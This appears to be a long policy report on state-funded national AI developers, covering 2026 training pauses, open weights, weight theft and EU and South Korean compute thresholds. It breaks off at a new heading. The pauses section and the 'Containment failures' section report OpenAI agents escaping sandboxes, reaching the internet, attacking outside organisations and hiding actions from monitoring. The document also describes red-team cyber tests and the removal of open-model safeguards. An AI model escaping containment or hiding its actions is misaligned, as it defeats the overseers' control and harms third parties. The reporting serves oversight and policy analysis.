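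American politicians may not find this reassuring. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing a race keeps up the demand for a bigger lead, whatever the benchmarks show. If she is right, people can cite even a follower that is falling further behind as a reason not to slow down.

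### Did foreign followers affect the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work in 2026, which partly tests the pausing argument. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

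On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to start pre-training its next flagship model in November, would wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. He said no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

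Both companies said they stopped for safety and security reasons. OpenAI said it resumed because it had fixed the flaws it found. None of these accounts mentions developers in South Korea, Japan, India, Canada or France as a reason to pause, to keep a pause short or to end it.

China does come up in the wider debate. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. Reuters reported both officials' remarks, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

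The pauses are weak evidence about longer ones because they were short. Even six weeks is less than half of 93 days, the smallest recent estimate of the open-weight lag. Companies may also have worried about foreign competitors without saying so. A year-long pause would be a much better test.

National developers that have no influence on today's race could limit how long a pause lasts if the leading developers agreed to slow down together. In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. If only the American companies paused, their lead over China would limit how long they could do so. If China also paused, the limit would be their lead over the best developer outside the agreement, which might be Mistral or the winner of South Korea's tender.

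Such a pause is possible even with many developers. Fudenberg and Koh's argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, provided each can see immediately when another stops. If firms find out slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. In their later paper, restraint also becomes harder when firms hide internal models from rivals for longer. More developers in more countries would mean more laboratories to watch, though a government that funds or partly owns a developer has some means of making it stop.

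### Containment failures and smaller laboratories

OpenAI later found that its own agents were probably behind the July attack on Hugging Face. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. In a separate review, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

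These failures happened at one of the richest AI companies in the world, and fixing such problems takes many people. Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has already moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and says it is moving over 100 more. A start-up in a national contest, or a consortium staffed by engineers on loan, would struggle to do the same. The assumption in the last row of the table of invented probabilities, that followers are twice as likely as leaders to do harm, is therefore not far-fetched.

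But a follower's models are also less able to escape. Even the best Chinese models trail the leading models by months at hacking, and most national models are weaker. By the time a follower has a model that could have found the Brotli flaw, a fixed version of Brotli will have been available for months. The follower still has to install it and find the flaws that exist only in its own systems. It could hire outside reviewers or, if the seller allows it, use a stronger foreign model to attack its defences. A programme that can buy 10,000 chips can afford this as well.

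### The case for more developers

Having only a few developers is dangerous in a different way. Governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A company or government that controlled AI systems able to do most of that work would need far less cooperation. Courts, voters and foreign states would have few ways to stop it if nobody else had comparable systems. Several strong developers in different countries would make this kind of monopoly less likely.

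The need to check American power is a serious argument for a second or third frontier developer outside the United States, but a weak one for a follower. A developer whose model is eight months behind might do little to restrain the owner of a much stronger one. A developer close enough to check American power would also push American companies to hurry. The benefit and the risk of a race therefore tend to rise together, and a country has to decide whether it fears unchecked American power more than a race.

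Fear of concentrated power can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government that thinks an American monopoly would be almost as bad as a disaster has an enmity close to 1, and its developer will accept very little safety to avoid losing. If the likely winner could credibly promise to share the benefits and limit its power, the others would have less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, but it limits the concentration of power only if the members really share control.

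If three companies supply most of the world's AI, a single fault could reach hospitals, banks and ministries in a hundred countries on the same day. More suppliers would limit the damage, but only if their models fail in different ways. A national model adapted from Llama or distilled from Claude may fail in the same ways as the original. Countries therefore have a safety reason to train from scratch, in addition to independence and culture. But models trained from scratch often still run on the same software, so a bug like the one in Brotli can affect all of them.

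**Competition.** Critics of slowing AI down, including some whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that regulation could protect established companies from challengers. The Civitas Institute argues that a competitive frontier market can produce well-behaved AI if customers know how risky each product is. That might work for faults that hurt the customer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent those. For example, a bank that chooses the safest chatbot for its customers does not stop someone else's model from escaping.

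An AI catastrophe would harm people in every country, but a handful of American companies and officials make most of the decisions that could cause or prevent one. In September 2026 the White House and six companies agreed on safety controls and audits, though Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed. Amodei proposes American federal laws to audit companies and ban dangerous models, but Canadians and Koreans have no vote on those laws or on the accord.

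Owning a national developer only partly solves this. Canada's shares in Cohere give it some influence over Cohere, but none over OpenAI. But a national team gives a government its own experts, who can independently judge American companies' claims about their models. The team doesn't need to have a frontier model, or even a trillion-parameter one, to do this.

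## Open weights, theft and who bears the harm

Most of the finished national models described so far have open weights. Anyone can download Mistral's Large 4, Sarvam 105B or the models that four South Korean teams published in July 2026. That includes people who would misuse such a model, most of whom live outside the country that built it.

### Why national developers publish

Governments that pay for a model usually want many companies to benefit, and open weights are a simple way to share it. According to CNAS, South Korea designed its contest to produce open-source models that businesses could use commercially. If the winners kept their weights private, the public money would mainly help them compete with domestic rivals.

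Publishing a model's weights for free also lets it spread without a large sales force. That helps companies like Upstage and Sarvam, which few foreign companies have heard of and whose sales forces are nothing like OpenAI's. According to CNAS, Mistral's models are the second most common choice, after Llama, among national projects that adapt another developer's model.

Buyers also find open weights easier to trust because they can run the model on their own servers. Mistral advertises this, offering institutions the power to "own, customize, and control their AI".

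Licence terms vary. News.at describes the licence for Large 4 as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights under its own terms, including the revenue limit that Kan and colleagues describe.

| Model | Country | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | South Korea | Apache 2.0; anyone may use, change and redistribute it, including commercially |
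| K-EXAONE 2.0, Solar Open2, A.X K2, Motif 3 | South Korea | Open weights |
| Sarvam 105B | India | Open weights |
| Large 4 | France | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License; selling access as a service needs a separate agreement |
| Kimi K3 | China | Custom licence; services earning over $20 million a year need a separate agreement |
| Noetra's planned models | Japan | Staged release; terms not set |

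These licence conditions mostly determine who can make money from a model. They do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal can download Large 4 and ignore them.

### What publication changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. AISI points out that the developer can also never monitor how people use the published model, ban users or fix a weakness in its safeguards for everyone. Mistral could release a safer version of Large 4, but anyone could keep using the old one.

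People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found this easy and cheap to do, according to an interview with the study's leader, Steph Guerra, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

A developer that controls access to its model can detect misuse and respond to it. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

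Closed models have weak safeguards too. The data company Scale AI worked with the US government's CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) to test about 30 frontier models on chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that when the models recognised the possible harm, they still answered in most cases.

Published refusal rates can make a model look safer than it is. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, and that Kimi K3 refuses 94 percent. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 long hacking tasks, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

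CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Defenders also build exploits to test their own systems, so it is hard to tell from the task alone whether the user is an attacker.

A developer that trains a model from scratch can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This takes more work to undo than other safeguards. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested the method on models that work with proteins. Filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore the weakened abilities. A government that adapts Llama cannot use this method, because Meta has already chosen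 the training data.

### The warning period

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have some months to prepare before anyone can download an open model with the same ability. For hacking, recent estimates of this lag range from four to seven months.

In one test, an open-weight model caught up even sooner. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete it too, and Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards.

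Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly available closed models succeeded in six and seven. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost $46.

One success in ten attempts is too little evidence to estimate the success rate precisely, and failed attempts on a real network could alert its owner. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a way in.

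Kimi K3 is much further behind at writing exploits, scoring 32 percent on a test of this skill compared with an average of 76 percent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and if it did, Claude's answers would have contained few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also delay dangerous skills in the open models that copy it.

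In biology, the warning period may be shorter, at least for knowledge. Guerra says the open-weight models in RAND's study were "quite comparable" to frontier models. CAISI also found a much smaller gap on difficult science questions than on exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on the science questions and 21 percent on exploits, while Mythos Preview scored 83 and 57 percent. The science questions also cover physics and chemistry, so they only indirectly measure dangerous biological knowledge.

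CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

Even getting correct answers from a model is a small part of carrying out a biological attack. Guerra notes that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and says it is very hard to test how much a model helps with the whole process. The institutes' findings therefore show that safeguards on open models are weak, but don't measure how likely an attack is.

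### What open weights are good for

Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused its requests. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. The companies argued that defenders need to find and fix flaws with models as capable as the attackers'.

People disagree about how much this helps. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Both can be right, since a security company can quickly turn a better model into protection, but a hospital with two IT staff has to wait for someone else to do it.

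Open weights give researchers access that a closed service rarely offers. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires examining a model's weights.

Poorer countries gain the most from open weights, relative to what they could build themselves. The University of Cape Town received a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that it plans to share with other African universities, according to CNAS. The grant would not have paid for A.X K2's final training run, but with open weights the centre can adapt and study models that cost far more to train.

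*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness, a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Mistral already does something similar. It published Large 4 but gives a specialised cybersecurity version only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense.

### How much danger a national model adds

A dangerous model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. The **added danger** of publishing a model is the expected harm with the model public minus the expected harm without it, given everything else that attackers can use. If attackers always choose the most capable public model, and another developer would eventually publish one as good, then:

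Added danger = (monthly harm with the new model − monthly harm without it) × months until an equally capable open model appears

When the new model is not the most capable one available, attackers ignore it, so the two monthly figures are equal and the added danger is zero.

Large 4 comes close to this case. According to Mistral's announcement, it scored 51 percent on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. Two Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored higher, at 56 and 57 percent. By this measure, an attacker who wanted the best free model had no reason to choose Large 4.

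Suppose Mistral had instead published a model that scored 63 percent, and that this raised the harm from attacks using open models from $10 million a month to $13 million. If a Chinese developer matched the model four months later, the added harm would be $3 million a month for four months, or $12 million. The dollar figures are invented, but they show why the length of a model's lead matters as much as the size of that lead. A full assessment would also subtract the harm from attacks that defenders prevented with the new model.

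The zero for Large 4 is only approximate. The Cyber Index measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs flaws, which is related to attacking but not the same. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. A model that is weaker overall can also still be the best for a particular crime. National developers work hard on local languages, so their models might add the most danger in fraud, where a convincing message in Korean or Hindi is more useful than skill at writing exploits.

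Small improvements can also add up. If ten developers each publish a model one point better than the last, each can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, but attackers can now download a model ten points better than before.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats, then compared it with other open and closed models. The copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

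Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such decisions rest on a standard that keeps changing and on a company's own rules, with no outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

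The danger a national model adds also depends on whether Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights. If they stopped, the best Korean or French model could become the best open-weight model in the world. The model would also be most valuable to its own government at that point, so a government whose national programme succeeds as insurance should expect harder decisions about what to release.

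### Theft

Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, but developers that publish models also have unreleased ones that could be stolen, as could Mistral's restricted cybersecurity version. A ministry that has trained a model on confidential records also needs to protect the model's weights.

The added danger from theft is defined the same way, by comparing the stolen model with those the thief can already use. A state that can already run the best Chinese models would gain little from a weaker Korean one. If South Korea's frontier programme succeeds, its weights will be worth stealing, and the programme will need much better security than the contest did. Theft gives the model to fewer people than publication does, but defenders may not know it has been stolen.

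**Limiting outgoing traffic.** A thief inside the network could copy out Large 4's 1.05 terabytes of weights in about 2.3 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copy would take 97 days. The servers could still answer users, since they could send roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second under that limit.

A capable state can also steal weights by bribing or threatening an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, or breaking into the building. To resist such attacks, a developer would have to let very few people read the weights, require a second person to approve every copy, keep the weights encrypted wherever possible, and have staff watching for intruders day and night. These measures slow down research, because engineers need to move weights around to do their work.

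**AI attackers.** Breaking in is becoming cheaper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test on the simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network had much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models gained control of its research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

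The test was easier than a real theft would be. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems too easily. The models also only had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, rather than smuggle out a terabyte of data. But AISI considers its results a minimum estimate of what these models can do.

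OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models trail it by four to seven months, the lag measured for earlier models, one with the same abilities could be free to download between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps in hacking ability.

**National developers' defences.** Outsiders know little about how well national developers protect their weights, but some programmes are set up in ways that make protection harder. Noetra has engineers on loan who will return to other employers, so it has to manage their access carefully. Developers that rent chips have to trust a cloud company's staff. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres, which gives it more control over who can reach the machines.

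The governments that sponsor national models are targets too. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have all recently suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop distillation, because copying a model this way requires only its answers. A company that sells access to a model therefore has to look for customers who are copying it, as well as protect the weights.

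### Who gains and who pays

When a state pays to build a model, most of what it gets in return stays at home, including control, trained engineers and a supplier under its own law. Most of the harm from misuse can fall on other countries. Suppose a South Korean open model brought the country $100 million in benefits and caused $1 billion of harm worldwide, spread evenly by population. South Koreans are about 0.6 percent of the world's population, so they would bear about $6 million of that harm. A government that counted only the effects on its own citizens would therefore publish the model.

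Harm won't spread evenly, because criminals look for victims with money or weak defences and countries differ in how much warning they get. AISI describes the warning period as a chance to prepare for defenders with access to the best closed models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers such access, but a hospital in a country with no members would face the same attacks a few months later without the same chance to prepare.

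Accidents can also affect other countries. None of the outside organisations that OpenAI's agents reached had agreed to take part in an experiment. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in Seoul or Paris could just as easily reach a company abroad.

Countries without their own model do get something in return when others publish weights, since they can download them for free. Closed models give them less, because they can buy access but the seller can withdraw it. These countries could therefore reasonably support open release in general and still object to a particular release, but they currently have no vote on either.

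A government that sponsors a model can correct part of this by itself. It can count foreign victims when it decides whether to publish the weights, and it can give early access to defenders in countries without a model. Early access would cost little compared with training, but each copy outside the developer's control makes a leak more likely.

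## Which laws reach national models

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both identify advanced models mainly by training compute. Neither law has separate rules for government-funded models. Because training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens, a national model with a trillion parameters can still fall outside the strictest duties under both laws.

### What the EU requires

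The AI Act has two compute thresholds. A model that generates language normally counts as a general-purpose model if its training compute exceeds the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. SK Telecom's A.X K1 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 20 times this threshold.

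The high threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the main dangers, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives their other duties:

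- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission counts theft of the weights as one.
- Protect the model and the computers that hold it.

These rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and offering it as a free download can count as placing it on the market. A public authority that commissions a model and offers it under its own name is the legal provider, so a ministry can't avoid the duties by hiring a company to train it.

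Open-source models below the high threshold are exempt from the documentation duties, but only if their licences are permissive enough. A.X K1's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify. Mistral's licence for Large 4 probably does not, because the Commission denies the exemption to models whose users need a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

### A trillion parameters below the line

Training a model like Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, takes about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. It reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold only after about 34 trillion tokens, or 32 trillion with the higher count of 52 billion active parameters. The Commission gives the formula that uses total parameters only for dense models, and Large 4 is a mixture of experts. Putting all 1.05 trillion of its parameters into the formula would lower the token count needed to reach the threshold to just 1.6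 trillion.

Nobody outside Mistral can tell whether Large 4 crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold without knowing how many tokens it was trained on. If each of Mistral's 3,800 chips ran as fast as SK Telecom's did on A.X K2, together they would reach the threshold in about 59 days.

The table compares several models and plans with both countries' thresholds. The two rows for planned clusters also assume the same efficiency as A.X K2 and count each Vera Rubin chip as three B200s.

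| Model or run | Training FLOP | Multiple of EU threshold (10^25) | Multiple of South Korean threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10^24 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Large 4's design, 30 trillion tokens (assumed) | 8.8 × 10^24 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Sarvam's planned cluster, three months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 4 | 0.4 |
| South Korea's frontier programme, 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | 12 | 1.2 |
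| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 5 |

Compute is a convenient test because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. But it is a poor guide to capability when some developers use chips and data much better than others. Motif 3, for example, ranked tenth in the world in August 2026. If Motif had put six months of the contest's standard allotment of 768 B200s into a single run, it would have used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's high threshold.

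### What counts as training

The Commission counts nearly all computation that adds to a model's capabilities, including post-training. A developer that generates private synthetic text must count the computation for all of it, even the samples it throws away. Failed experiments, safety tests and the training of separate reward models do not count.

Post-training can therefore take a model past the threshold. After 30 trillion tokens of pre-training, a model of Large 4's design would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP below it. Generating about 3 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning, and training on all of them, would use that much compute.

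A national developer could copy valuable skills from a stronger model through distillation while adding very little to the computation that counts toward a legal threshold. The developer has to count the computation used to generate the stronger model's answers, but not the computation used to train that model. Even if each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax reportedly took from Claude had been 10,000 tokens long, and Claude used a trillion parameters for every token, generating them would have taken less than 3 percent of the EU's high threshold.

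The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10^25.

**Adapted models.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company or ministry that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The health ministry's medical training described earlier would use about 0.2 percent of the compute of a 30-trillion-token training run. Nearly all adapted national models will fall below this limit, even though further training can remove the original developer's safeguards.

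### Moving a model across the line

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list of factors the Commission must consider, which starts with the number of parameters. Having a trillion parameters could therefore make a model more likely to be designated, even though parameter count doesn't affect the compute threshold.

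A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be on the list. The Commission defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at the time, so the developer can say its model is well behind them. Sarvam could use this argument if its model crosses the threshold next year. It would have to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and could not cite its safeguards as evidence of low risk.

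This comparison with the frontier is a weakness in the law, because progress at OpenAI or Anthropic makes a follower's model less advanced by comparison but no safer. A model nine months behind the best can still do whatever alarmed people about the best model nine months ago, and attackers may find it more useful if its weights are public.

The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. The Commission had planned to review it in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the figure in the law had not changed by late July. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Mistral would need about 19 months on its 3,800 chips to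 train a model that reached it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order safety measures and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, an order to withdraw it would stop only new official downloads.

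The Commission's AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked about security, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

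The Commission has not named the recipients, so we don't know whether Mistral was one of them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley (2026) puts the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's high threshold. Companies whose systems exceed it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report to the government on how they do so.

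No team in the Korean contest is likely to pass that threshold soon. Even at the optimistic speed assumed earlier for national clusters, 1,000 B200s would take more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The new frontier programme's 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could get there in about 74 days, so the first Korean model above the threshold may well be one that the government partly owns.

In January the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is surprising, since Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute is five times the threshold. The explanation may be that compute is not the only test. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that adds a second criterion.

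The penalties are light. For at least the first year, officials will advise companies instead of investigating or fining them, and may extend this period. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,300. At the ministry's estimate of chip rental prices, the maximum fine would rent 1,000 B200s for three hours.

Korean law also sets duties for "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as energy, transport and finance. These duties do not depend on training compute, and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both these and the compute-based rules. A smaller national model could come under the law because of how a bank or power company uses it. But in January the government said that no service in the country yet met the definition of high-impact, which covers only fully automated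 systems.

### Japan, India, Canada and China

None of these four countries had a comparable compute threshold in law at the start of 2026. Japan passed an AI promotion law in 2025 that lets the government investigate harm and give developers guidance but includes no fines. The ministry's control over Noetra's future funding gives it far more influence than this law does.

India's government published AI guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws, such as those on data protection, instead of proposing a new one. Sarvam's planned model could use four times as much compute as the EU's high threshold without triggering any special duties in India.

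Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Cohere has signed a 2023 voluntary code on advanced AI, but breaking it carries no legal penalty.

China regulates services more than models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep banned content out of their services. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules can apply to a small chatbot that the EU and South Korea would ignore, but they don't cover models that a company offers only abroad.

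| Jurisdiction | What triggers the main duties | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, apparently with a second test | Risk management, user protection, reporting | Up to 30 million won after an ignored order |
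| Japan | No compute threshold | Cooperation with government policy | No fines under the AI law |
| India | No compute threshold | Existing laws, such as data protection | Depends on the law broken |
| Canada | No compute threshold | Voluntary code | None under the code |
| China | Offering a service to the Chinese public | Content controls; for some services, assessment and registration | Depends on the law broken |

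### Models for civil and military use

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies. The reasons include the special character of defence policy and the role of international law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

A model for both civil and military use is not exclusively military. If Mistral sold the same model to banks and the French army, it would still have duties for the civilian product, although the Act would not govern the army's use of the model. If Mistral trained a separate version for the army alone, the Act would probably not cover that version. Regulators could learn something about the military version from tests of the civilian model, but they would learn less as the army trained its version further.

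A model can also move from military to civilian use. Suppose a defence ministry trains a model in secret and later offers it to hospitals. The civilian release would bring the model under the Act, and the ministry would need to document training it had hidden from outsiders, which would be much easier if it had kept records from the start.

Policing is a harder case because only national security is excluded, and Verfassungsblog points out that it is difficult to separate from public security. A police force could claim that a model for investigating terrorism falls under national security, then use it to investigate ordinary crimes.

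The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act exempts research and development before release, so a model that a government never releases may also fall outside the law. South Korea also excludes AI for purely defence or security purposes. These exclusions depend on a model's purpose, not its danger, even though agents that escaped from a military laboratory could do as much damage as agents from a civilian one.

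### Do governments go easy on their champions?

A government that has funded a national developer has reasons to protect it from strict rules. South Korea's science ministry administers the AI Basic Act, but it also chooses the contest's winners and plans to buy shares in frontier developers. If the ministry found that a model it had funded was unsafe, it would have to explain the funding.

Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so France can't quietly ignore a violation by Mistral. This safeguard is partial, because the Commission also wants European alternatives to American AI, and one commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both technological sovereignty and security.

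The clearest case of lobbying by national developers came in 2023, while the EU was writing the Act, when Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha opposed strict rules for general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final law kept binding duties, but it applied the strictest ones only above the compute threshold and gave open-source developers exemptions. A few weeks after member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended lighter rules as a way to protect European independence.

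In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive and other European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Those rules affect Mistral most directly, and it prepared to follow them by signing the EU's code of practice for such models.

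In South Korea, the public objections came mostly from companies outside the contest. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, criticised the draft decree's rules on transparency and high-impact AI. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey in which 98 percent of 101 local AI start-ups had no system for complying.

Korea's high threshold is weak evidence that it favours its own developers, since California uses the same figure and is home to the world's leading developers. The small fines and the grace period are better evidence that Korea puts growth first, but they also benefit foreign companies. The ministry's decision on whether the law applies to the frontier programme's model, once there is one, will be a fairer test of favouritism.

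State funding can also make developers more careful. Canada could withhold later payments if Cohere stopped working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and South Korea's contest gave some credit for risk management. Neither arrangement sets a public safety standard that a model must meet before release.

Conditions like these can apply to models that fall below every compute threshold, and losing the next payment would hurt a developer far more than a fine of 30 million won. But a government that stops paying also damages its own investment. It is more likely to act if it sets the conditions before it spends the money. South Korea can still require testing and incident reporting in the tender for its frontier programme.

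## Who tests national models

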